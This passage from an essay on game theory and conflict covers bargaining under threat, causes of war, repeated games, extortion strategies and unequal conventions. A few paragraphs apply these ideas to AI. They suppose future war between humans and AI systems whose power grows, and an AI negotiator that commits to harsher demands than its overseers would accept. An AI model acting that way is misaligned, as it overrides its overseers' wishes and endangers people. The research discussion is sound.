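A's share depends only on the difference between the two sides' prospects in a fight, so A gains from anything that worsens B's prospects more than its own. Suppose the odds are 0.7 again, but A acquires a crueller weapon, and fighting would now cost A 14 units and B 30. A fight would be more wasteful for both, but A's share of the settlement rises from 70 to 78.

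| | A wins with probability 0.7, costs 10 and 10 | A wins with probability 0.95, costs 5 and 5 | A wins with probability 0.7, costs 14 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fighting is worth to A | 60 | 90 | 56 |
| What fighting is worth to B | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Divisions both prefer to a fight | A gets 60 to 80 | A gets 90 to 100 | A gets 56 to 100 |
| Nash's division | 70 to 30 | 95 to 5 | 78 to 22 |
| Division if A makes the only offer | 80 to 20 | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 |
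| What a fight would destroy | 20 | 10 | 44 |

A can profit from the ability to be cruel without ever using it, like a mugger who only has to show his knife. The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed that all bargaining takes place with a possible conflict in the background. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, he wrote that what a nation can achieve by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war.

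#### The objection to threat advantage

The philosopher John Rawls denied that a division like this could be just. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. People adopt principles of justice partly to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning, so a principle that bases shares on them defeats that purpose.

Rawls was criticizing an example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians in neighbouring rooms. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. If both play at once, the noise bothers Luke more than Matthew. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should have more evenings. Rawls objected that Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he minds the noise less, which gives him an advantage in making threats but has nothing to do with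 what he deserves.

David Gauthier, who also wanted to base morality on bargaining, tried to meet this objection in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that the starting point for a bargain must exclude whatever one party has gained by making the other worse off. Suppose A and B would each grow 40 units if they left each other alone, and could grow 100 in total by working together. If the starting point is 40 each, Nash's rule gives them 50 each, even if A could easily win a fight. B's share rises from 5 to 50 under the same rule because the bargain no longer starts from what A could do to B.

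The best defense of threat-based terms is practical. If A can get 90 by fighting and B insists on a fair 50, A will fight and B will get nothing on average, so B is better off accepting 5. An adviser who cared only about B would therefore tell B to accept bad terms unless someone else could protect B or B could become stronger. But this advice about dealing with A doesn't give A any right to the other 95 units. Even if Nash's rule accurately predicts what two clever bargainers will agree to, Rawls's objection to it as a standard of fairness would still stand.

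A and B have a reason to settle because fighting is wasteful, but B's share of the grain depends on how well B could fight.

### Why fights happen anyway

If there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting, something must explain why two competent agents fail to reach it. Fearon considered three explanations: they may have private information and reasons to lie about it, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or they may be unable to divide what they are fighting over.

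#### Bluffing

Suppose A still wins with probability 0.7 and a fight would still cost A 10 units, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. B's cost is 10 units with probability 0.75 and 2 units with probability 0.25. A makes a single demand.

If A demands 72 units, B will accept whether its cost of fighting is 10 or 2, because even at the lower cost it would get only 28 by fighting. If A demands 80, B will accept if its cost is 10 but fight if its cost is 2. Demanding 80 gives A a three in four chance of getting 80 and a one in four chance of getting 60, which averages 75. That is better than a certain 72, so a rational A demands 80 and accepts a one in four chance of war.

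B could try to prevent this by telling A that its cost is only 2. But if A believed that, B would also have reason to say so when its cost was 10, because it would get 28 units instead of 20. A therefore learns nothing from the claim. B can make its claim more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops. Fearon pointed out that this works only if a weaker or less determined B would be reluctant to do the same, and the steps that best meet this condition often carry a real risk of war.

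He saw this problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had reason to sound determined whatever it intended. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

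A side may also hide its strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not have convinced the Russians by announcing this, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

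When two sides disagree about who would win, the bargaining range can seem to vanish. If A believes it would win with probability 0.7 and B believes it would win with probability 0.6, A wants at least 60 units and B wants at least 50. Fearon argued that fully rational agents would realise they couldn't both be right, and would treat a stubborn opponent as evidence that the opponent was stronger than expected. But he knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way during a crisis. He suggested that the limits of human reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than secrets do. This supports the optimistic argument, because a more capable agent might make fewer such mistakes.

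Hidden information explains some wars better than others. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, noted that people who have fought each other for several years usually know how strong and determined the other side is. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell also gave the example of Britain before the Second World War, which made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it learned more. If ignorance had been the only obstacle to a deal, better information should have made war less likely.

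#### Deals that one side would break

A *commitment problem* arises when both sides would prefer some deal to a fight, but one of them would later have a reason to break it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again, but that reason doesn't apply when breaking the promise kills the other person.

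A first-strike advantage creates the same problem between states. Suppose A would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first and 0.55 if B did, and fighting still costs each side 10 units. A won't keep the peace for less than 75 units. B would win with probability 0.45 if it struck first, so it won't keep the peace for less than 35. Satisfying both would take 110 units, but they have only 100. A 70 to 30 split would still be better for both than an ordinary war, but each would be tempted to break it with a surprise attack. Fearon doubted that this problem often starts wars on its own. He thought it more likely to make other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

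#### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some stakes can't be divided, such as a throne that two princes claim. If A must get all of a stake or none of it, no division lies between 60 and 80 units, so A and B may seem to have no alternative to fighting.

Fearon thought this was possible in principle but rare. Governments can often pay each other or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have used lotteries to decide which of them would get a construction contract.

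Powell showed that a lottery always solves the problem in theory. A war is a kind of lottery in which A gets the throne with probability 0.7 and each side loses 10 by fighting. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, the lottery would be worth 70 to A and 30 to B, rather than 60 and 20. But the loser could then go to war for the throne anyway. Powell concluded that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem, like a lawsuit that the parties could settle cheaply by arbitration if the loser would accept the result.

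### A war to prevent a worse peace

Commitment problems can be severe even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide in each of ten rounds, and they value later rounds as much as the first. They can fight once. The winner takes everything from that round on, and each side loses 10 units in the fight. A's chance of winning is 0.7 in the first round, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance falls to 0.3 from the second round on.

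If A fights at once, it wins 1,000 units with probability 0.7 and pays 10, so fighting is worth 690.

If A keeps the peace, it can get at most all 100 units in the first round. Nine rounds and 900 units then remain. By then B would win a fight with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 630 − 10 = 620 to B. B won't accept less than 620 of the 900 units, which leaves A at most 280. Peace is therefore worth at most 380 to A, and A attacks.

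A fight in the first round is worth 290 to B. Dividing the grain 700 to 300 over the ten rounds would be better for both sides, and B would promise to do so. But to keep that promise, B would have to go on accepting about 300 units even once it could get 620 by fighting. A knows this, so the promise is worthless. Fearon emphasised that the declining side may fight because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear that the rising side will attack.

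Powell's general condition for this kind of war is that the shift in power is larger than the saving from peace. Between the first round and the second, the value to B of fighting rises from 290 to 620, an increase of 330, while a fight would destroy only 20. To keep the peace, each side would have to lose at least 165 by fighting, instead of 10.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's odds fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in equal steps over the ten rounds, peace could give A almost 699 units, slightly more than it would get by fighting. If A cared only about the first round, it would keep the peace and take its 100 units, because fighting would be worth only 60. Patience can sustain cooperation in repeated dealings, but here it gives A a reason to attack, because a patient A also considers what it would lose in later rounds.

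B would even gain by giving up some of its future strength. If B could make sure that A's odds never fell below 0.65, A would prefer peace, and B would get at least 305 units instead of 290. Fearon interpreted an old European diplomatic custom this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. The custom works only if one side can hand over or limit its power in a way the other can trust.

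In 1914 some German leaders were willing to risk war partly because Russia's army was growing, though Fearon didn't think this was enough to cause the war on its own. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same reasoning to future conflicts between people and AI systems, which may become more powerful as they gain data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps. AI systems that expected to become much stronger would find it hard to make believable promises about what they would accept later.

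#### Losing ground without a war

The stake can also be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns feared that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wanted to avoid.

Powell reports a later model by Fearon in which, despite this problem, the two sides never fight if every small gain in territory brings only a small gain in military strength. The side making the demands asks each time for just enough to leave the other indifferent between fighting and giving in. The other side gives in, which leaves it a little weaker and makes the next demand harder to refuse.

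Judged only by the waste from fighting, this settlement is a complete success, though the side giving up land might disagree. That side never gets less in total than it could have got by fighting, but this minimum keeps falling as it weakens.

#### When keeping the peace costs more than fighting

Even a settlement uses up resources, which the example has left out so far. B gets 30 units rather than 5 only because it can defend itself, and weapons are expensive. Hirshleifer stressed that even peaceful people have to divide their effort between producing things and protecting them.

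Suppose each side must use 3 units a round on arms to keep A's odds at 0.7 for all ten rounds. Over those rounds, an armed peace uses up 60 units and leaves 940 to share. A single war uses up 20 and leaves 980, because the winner no longer needs an army. Fighting is worth 690 to A and 290 to B. Peace can't give both sides that much, so two efficient agents may choose to fight.

Powell found something like this reasoning in a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would drive the country into war or "some form of dictatorial government". A and B could do better still by agreeing to disarm, which would save all 60 units, but each would then have to trust the other not to rearm in secret.

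### Coase, and the bargains that the powerful cannot make

Economists have a more general argument that people will bargain to avoid waste. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase examined cases where one person's business harms another's. His central idea, which others later named the *Coase theorem*, is that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever initially has the legal right.

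A baker's smoke does five pounds' worth of damage a week to her neighbour's washing, and a taller chimney would cost three pounds a week. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the baker will build the chimney, because that is cheaper than paying for the washing. If the baker has a right to make smoke, the neighbour will pay her between three and five pounds a week to build it. The baker builds the chimney either way, but the neighbour is at least three pounds a week worse off without the right to clean air.

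The theorem is controversial partly because people have used the name for several different claims. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) traces this confusion and works out a version that is valid as economic logic. The most important condition of that version is that bargaining costs nothing, and Coase knew that in real life it often costs a great deal.

Fearon's argument resembles Coase's, with military strength in place of legal rights. In both, the parties have a reason to remove waste, but a party that starts with little has no protection. But Coase's bargainers also have courts to enforce their contracts. The economist Daron Acemoglu asked in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) whether the same logic could work between those who hold political power and those who don't. If it did, even selfish rulers would choose efficient laws and institutions, because everyone could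 share the gains.

Acemoglu argued that it usually fails, because nobody can enforce a contract against the people who control the state. Suppose farmers grow 100 units and a ruler takes 60. If the farmers drained their fields, which would take work worth 20 units to them, they could grow 150. The ruler could then take 70 and leave the farmers 80, or 60 after subtracting the work, so both sides would gain. But once the fields were drained, the ruler could take 110 and leave the farmers the same 40 as before, or only 20 after subtracting the work. The farmers foresee this and don't drain the fields.

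The ruler might instead offer to give up power in return for a pension of 70 units a year. This fails for the opposite reason. Once he had no power, he couldn't make the farmers pay him. So he stays in power, and the country keeps an arrangement that wastes 30 units a year, even though he may be perfectly rational and good at getting what he wants. He would accept a better deal if he could find one that both sides would keep.

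Rulers may also block improvements that threaten their position. Acemoglu and James Robinson later described how the governments of Austria and Russia resisted railways and factories in the first half of the nineteenth century. The rulers feared that economic change would weaken their hold on power, and they would gain little from a richer country if they no longer ruled it.

*The Political Coase Theorem* tested part of this reasoning in a laboratory experiment. Players reached better outcomes overall when they had more ways to commit, even when only some players could make commitments and when using them required a transfer of political power. The result supports Acemoglu's diagnosis, although the players did not risk losing real political power, as rulers do.

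Hirshleifer thought economists had paid too much attention to how people get rich by making things that others want, and too little to how they get rich by taking what others have made. He contrasted Coase's theorem, that people never pass up a chance to gain by cooperating, with one he named after Machiavelli, that people never pass up a chance to gain by exploiting someone else. He thought each was only part of the truth. For example, A will avoid a wasteful war because that saves it 10 units, but it will also buy the crueller weapon because that raises its share by 8.

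### Conflict between highly capable agents

Much of what goes wrong in these examples comes from ignorance and broken promises, so more capable agents might do better. Clifton and two co-authors at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering, have examined whether this would be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. They start from the same puzzle as Fearon and ask which causes of conflict would remain.

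Greater ability could remove some of the obstacles to a settlement. Two machines might inspect each other's programs, which would make bluffing difficult. They might also rewrite themselves so that they could not break an agreement. If they could do both reliably, secrets and commitment problems would be much less of an obstacle. But the researchers note that an agent might find it risky to open itself to inspection in the early stages of a race between AI systems, and that there may be basic limits on how well one complex program can predict another.

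A stronger ability to make binding commitments helps two sides keep a peace treaty, but it also makes their threats more credible and can cause a war. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, with odds of 0.7 and costs of 10 each, if A can bind itself to fight unless it gets 79 units, B's best response is to accept 21. If B binds itself first and demands 39, A's best response is to accept 61. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. If they commit at the same moment, their demands add up to 118 units, and both must carry out a fight that neither wanted.

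Honesty and reliability would not help if the agents wanted conflict. The researchers give spite and a love of risk as examples of preferences that could make a fight attractive. If only A is spiteful, it can still do better by settling, as long as the settlement leaves B with no more than a fight would. A takes 80 units, B gets the same 20 as in a fight, and A saves its own costs of fighting. Spite makes A's terms harsher but doesn't necessarily cause a war. But if each side cares more about a unit the other loses than about a unit it gains itself, no division of the grain is better for both than the fight.

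A's spite is more dangerous when B is very weak. Suppose A would win with probability 0.95, and that in a fight A would lose 5 units and B would suffer the equivalent of 25. Fighting is then worth 90 to A and −20 to B. The harshest division of the grain gives A all 100 units and B zero, which is still better for B than fighting. But if A values each unit of B's loss at more than half a unit of its own gain, A would rather fight even if B offered all the grain.

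A system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its overseers want. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that intent alignment isn't enough to prevent conflicts that the overseers would reject on reflection. A system might be good at most tasks but bad at bargaining, or it might misunderstand what its overseers would give up to avoid a fight. For example, a machine negotiating for a government might commit itself to demanding 79 units because it was told to get the best deal it could, when the government would have taken 65 rather than risk a war.

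## Repeated dealings and reciprocity

Many bargains fail because one side would later have a reason to break them. The philosopher David Hume described two neighbours whose corn ripens on different days. Each could use the other's help, but neither gives it, because neither trusts the other to return the favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats this story as an early version of that game. But when people will need each other again, each can make the other worse off for breaking a promise.

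Suppose A and B each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to help with the other's harvest. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and staying at home "defecting". These are only names for moves, and someone who cooperates alone ends up worse off than if neither had helped. The usual payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
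| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B helps, A gets 5 by staying at home and 3 by helping. If B stays at home, A gets 1 by staying at home too and nothing by helping. A therefore does better by staying at home whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So, like the two prisoners who betray each other, they both choose the selfish option and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by helping.

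### The threat to stop helping

Now suppose there is a harvest every year, with no known last year. A's *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values a gain one year later relative to the same gain now. If the discount factor is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today. A chance that the two will stop dealing with each other lowers the discount factor further.

Suppose both farmers help until one of them fails to, and then never help again. If *δ* is the discount factor, A can expect 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² and so on by continuing to help, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). If A defects, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which adds up to 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Helping is at least as good when

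3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*,

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, helping is worth 30 and defecting only 14. With a discount factor of 0.4, helping is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat fails.

The threat also fails if both farmers know which harvest will be the last. Neither has a reason to help in the final year, so neither loses any future help by defecting the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, discuss one exception. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other isn't fully rational, both may cooperate for most of a long game to protect their reputations.

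This is the best support so far for the claim that efficient agents treat others well. A doesn't have to feel any affection for B, as long as A is patient and B's future help is worth having. But the result depends on how much A would lose if B stopped helping. If A can hire a machine and get 2.5 a year without B, the discount factor has to be at least 0.8 for A to keep cooperating. If A can get 3 or more without B, no amount of patience is enough. The same is true if B has nothing to offer or withhold.

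### Axelrod's tournaments

Refusing ever to help again would hurt both farmers if one of them failed to help with one harvest by mistake. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for rules that did well against many different opponents. He invited people to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and Axelrod ranked them by average score.

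Fourteen programs entered the first tournament. The winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for Tat also won the second tournament, against a field of sixty-three programs, including itself, whose authors knew the results of the first. For the second tournament, Axelrod stopped telling entrants how long the games would last, so that nobody could plan to defect at the end.

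Axelrod thought tit for tat succeeded because it was never the first to defect, punished defection immediately, resumed cooperating as soon as its opponent did and was easy to understand. It could not outscore its opponent in a single game, since it defected only after the opponent had. It won because it got many opponents to cooperate, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places.

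Later work has made Tit for Tat look less special. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. Axelrod's result was likely but not certain, even with the same entrants. The programs were also unusually cooperative, cooperating in 75 percent of moves on average, partly because many of their designers had Tit for Tat in mind.

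Mistakes cause more trouble. If two copies of Tit for Tat play each other and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. In a long game with occasional errors, their average payoff approaches 2.25, the same as if they chose moves by tossing coins. More forgiving rules avoid this. Per Molander's formula gives the highest share of defections a player can forgive without rewarding less generous opponents, which is one in three with these payoffs. When Knight and colleagues added a 1 percent chance of error to the second tournament, several middling programs overtook Tit for Tat, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than average.

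They also ran a tournament with 272 programs. Most of the leaders had been trained by machine learning, and the best of Axelrod's original entrants came sixteenth. The leaders cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker opponents. Axelrod's design also gave every player the same power to reward and punish, whereas people dealing with a much stronger agent have less of that power than the agent does.

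### What patience makes possible

Permanent cooperation is one of many stable arrangements between patient players. Both can also defect forever, since neither gains by being the only one to help. According to the *folk theorem*, if players are patient enough, any feasible division that gives each of them more than they can secure alone can be an *equilibrium*, an arrangement that no one can gain by departing from while the others stick to it.

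The payoff a player can "secure alone" is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, which either player can guarantee by always defecting.

Suppose B helps with every harvest, but A helps only every other year. Over two years A gets 3 + 5 and B gets 3 + 0, so they average 4 and 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both stop helping for good. B is most tempted to defect in a year when A is due to help, because defecting would get B 5 units that year instead of 3. But if the discount factor is at least 0.85, B still does better by keeping to the pattern, and A has even less reason to depart from it.

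This arrangement is stable and Pareto efficient. An even split is also an equilibrium, and so are divisions more lopsided than this one, up to the point where A averages almost 4.33 and B barely more than 1.

The difficult part of the proof is making the threats believable, since punishing someone often leaves the punisher worse off. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this for two players by having both switch to punishing moves for a fixed number of rounds after any breach. Refusing to take part restarts the punishment. With more than two players, they needed an extra condition so that the group could reward those who had carried out a punishment.

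Repetition therefore makes bargains easier to keep, whatever their terms. It can enforce a fair exchange of help between neighbours or a yearly tribute from one to the other. The theorem doesn't predict which they will arrive at. It does set a minimum for B's share, but that minimum is lower if A can do B more harm, much as in a single bargain under threat.

### Extortion

An unequal arrangement like this seems to need both players to settle into the same pattern. But Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose an unequal relationship between the two scores alone. A can choose a rule that fixes its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 at a chosen multiple of B's gain, whatever B does. If the multiple is 3, then in the long run

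A's average − 1 = 3 × (B's average − 1).

A needs to remember only the previous round. One rule that enforces a multiple of 3 is:

- If both cooperated, A cooperates with probability 11/13.
- If only A cooperated, A cooperates with probability 1/2.
- If only B cooperated, A cooperates with probability 7/26.
- If both defected, A defects.

Suppose B always cooperates. A then cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which it cooperated, and 7/26 after a round in which it defected. In the long run A must stop cooperating as often as it starts again, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, because 7 × 2/13 equals 4 × 7/26. A gets 3 in each of those seven rounds and 5 in each of the other four, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. B gets 3 in each of the seven rounds and nothing in the other four, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91.

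| What B does | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

B can lower A's payoff by defecting, but only by lowering its own too. Its best reply is to cooperate every time, even though A then gets nearly twice as much as B. A can demand a larger multiple, but B's best possible average then falls towards 1, and B has less reason to cooperate. As with Bruno, the only limit on A's demands is that B must still gain by cooperating. Tit for Tat is the fair strategy in the same family, with a multiple of 1.

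The rule works best on an opponent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score. B might instead reason that A can change the rule, and refuse to cooperate until A offers better terms. Both then lose until one gives in. Press and Dyson point out that B's resistance is pointless if A has set the rule and "gone to lunch". A therefore benefits from being unable or unwilling to respond, although Tit for Tat succeeded by responding quickly.

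#### Why generosity can win in a population

An extortioner does well against someone who gives in, but badly against another extortioner. If A and B each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, both can get a payoff of only 1. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) used this weakness to argue that extortion loses out when many players meet and copy whoever is doing well.

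In their game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3, so each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A *generous* player is willing to settle on mutual cooperation. If the other player departs from it, the generous player punishes only mildly and accepts a bigger loss than the other player does.

Suppose extortioners insist on three times the other player's gain, while generous players keep the other's loss, compared with mutual cooperation, at 0.6 of their own. Their long-run payoffs are:

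| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner gets | 0 | 1 |
| A generous player gets | 0.33 | 2 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner wins, 1 to 0.33. But in a large population of generous players, a lone extortioner gets 1 while everyone else gets about 2. In a large population of extortioners, a lone generous player gets 0.33 while everyone else gets almost nothing. So generosity spreads in both cases.

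Stewart and Plotkin proved that a generous rule of this kind resists replacement by any other rule if that fraction, 0.6 in the example, is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1), where *N* is the size of the population. A fraction of 0.6 is therefore enough in a population of eight or more. In a very large population the minimum falls to just over a half, so a player who is too lenient with defectors will still lose out. In their simulations, which allowed any rule based on the previous round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust generous rules as chance would predict.

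The proof assumes that differences in payoff have only a small effect on whom people copy, and that anyone can meet anyone. Its main limitation for the wider argument is that it describes competition among many interchangeable players. A single ruler or dominant firm rarely deals with an equal, so it avoids the losses that make extortion fail in a large population, where extortioners meet each other. With only two players, the extortioner in the table gets three times as much.

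#### How people respond

People often resist extortion even when it costs them money. In an experiment reported in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against computer programs that were either extortionate or generous. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, but people refused to cooperate fully with them, so they earned less than the generous programs did.

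*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a later experiment in which extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned how their opponent behaved, they cooperated with both kinds of program about equally often. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

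This fits Press and Dyson's reasoning, since it makes little sense to teach a lesson to a program that can't learn it. People in the first experiment were protected by their anger, which made them willing to lose money over unfairness. A purely efficient victim would have given in sooner. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that prizes for beating the other player may also help extortioners.

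### Unfair conventions without ill will

Unequal terms can also become customary without anyone intending them. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated agents who meet in random pairs to divide 100 units. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70. If the demands total 100 or less, both agents get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

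| | B demands 70 | B demands 50 | B demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands 70 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| A demands 50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| A demands 30 | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

*(A's payoff comes first.)*

The agents remember what their most recent opponents demanded and assume that the next one will behave similarly. They usually choose the demand they expect to gain the most from, but occasionally choose at random. Half of the agents have one visible mark and half have another, like brown or blue eyes. The mark doesn't affect ability or need, but agents remember it and treat the two groups separately.

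Suppose a brown-eyed agent remembers twenty blue-eyed opponents, and by chance ten of them demanded 70 and ten demanded 50. Demanding 70 from the next one would bring nothing, demanding 50 would bring 25 on average, and demanding 30 would bring 30 for certain, so the agent demands 30. Its blue-eyed opponent now remembers a brown-eyed agent who demanded only 30, which gives it a reason to demand 70 next time and so makes further concessions more likely.

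In one run with 50 agents of each kind, members of the same group came to share equally after 225 periods, while one group regularly took 70 in bargains with the other. Every agent responded sensibly to experience, and these bargains wasted nothing. In another run, the dominant group shared equally among themselves, while members of the other group often failed to agree with one another and lost much of what they could have had.

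Axtell and colleagues also showed that equal sharing is the most stable outcome in the very long run, if agents remember enough and rarely choose at random. But the group getting 30 may wait a very long time for equal sharing. Escapes from a class system were so rare, even with ten agents of each kind, that the researchers did not try to measure the waiting time. They presented individual runs and did not count how often classes emerged.

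When the two groups are the same size, which one loses is a matter of luck. Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, argued that a difference in size can put the minority at a disadvantage, even without prejudice or any difference in ability. In a community of 10 brown-eyed and 90 blue-eyed people who meet at random, about 91 percent of a brown-eyed person's meetings are with blue-eyed people, while only about 10 percent of a blue-eyed person's are with brown-eyed people. Minority members therefore learn to deal with the majority much faster than the majority learns to deal with them, so they are the ones who adapt.

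*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) found that when two separate populations adapt to each other, extortion benefits the one that evolves more slowly. Biologists had already described a similar effect between species and named it the Red King effect.

A calculation with the 30, 50 and 70 game indicates the size of the effect in an extreme case, where minority members adapt at once and the majority changes very slowly. If the majority is equally likely to start with any mixture of the three demands, the minority's best response is 30 in 33 percent of cases, 50 in 46 percent and 70 in 21 percent. The majority gradually adjusts to match. The outcome is unequal in 54 percent of cases, and the minority gets the smaller share in about three-fifths of those.

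The direction of the effect depends on which demands are possible. If nobody can demand 50, the same calculation gives the minority the larger share in 57 percent of cases, because the minority learns quickly and is now more likely to meet a majority it can exploit with high demands than one it must accommodate with low demands. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found that the minority's disadvantage grows when people avoid risk or prefer dealing with their own group.

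Evidence from real people is still thin. Mohseni, O'Connor and a co-author divided volunteers into a larger and a smaller group and had them play a bargaining game repeatedly. Over 14 trials with a total of 112 participants, members of the smaller groups ended up with less, a statistically significant difference. The researchers called the results suggestive. Laboratory experiments with about eight people at a time can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of the disadvantage real minorities suffer comes from it rather than from prejudice, law or force.

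Once a convention gives the majority 70 units and the minority 30, neither side can gain by abandoning it alone. A minority member who demands 50 from someone expecting 70 gets nothing, and a majority member who asks for only 50 gives up 20 units. If both sides became better at pursuing their own gain, they would only stick to the convention more reliably. In Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor therefore recommends explicit social rules against particular inequities.

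## When the strong rule the weak instead of trading with them

Someone who demands 70 of every 100 units of grain still has to find a partner who will accept 30. A much stronger agent may not need to bargain, because it can take control of the people who grow the grain and decide each year how much to leave them. If control takes few resources, an efficient agent may prefer ruling to trading, and its subjects' welfare then depends on what reasons it has for restraint.

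### Bandits who settle down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the economist Mancur Olson, compares two kinds of bandit. A *roving bandit* robs a village and moves on. He has no reason to leave anything, because the next bandit would take it, and villagers who expect to lose everything have little reason to grow more than they can hide. A *stationary bandit* holds one territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share. He wants the villagers to keep farming because he will get part of next year's harvest. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but Feng also suppressed other bandits, and Olson thought most people in Feng's territory preferred him to the roving bandits.

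Suppose a territory produces 100 units of grain with no tax and 100 × (1 − *t*) units at tax rate *t*. The ruler gets *t* times the grain produced at that rate.

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who wants as much grain as possible taxes at 50 percent. Above that rate, he loses more from the smaller harvest than he gains from his larger share. His subjects keep 25 units, which is far better than nothing. But output is half of what it could be, and his subjects have a quarter of what they would have without him.

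They also work less, which makes up for some of the loss. Suppose each unit takes more effort than the one before, from almost no effort for the first to a full unit's worth for the hundredth. People then stop working when the effort of growing another unit would be worth more than the share they keep, which gives exactly the outputs in the table. Without a tax, they grow 100 units for effort worth 50, a net gain of 50. Under the ruler, they keep 25 units for effort worth 12.5, a net gain of 12.5. He gains 25 and they lose 37.5, so his rule fails even the Kaldor–Hicks test. Everyone would be better off if he stopped taxing the harvest and they gave him a fixed 30 units a year, but they would have to trust him not to demand more later.

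#### Rulers with a wider stake

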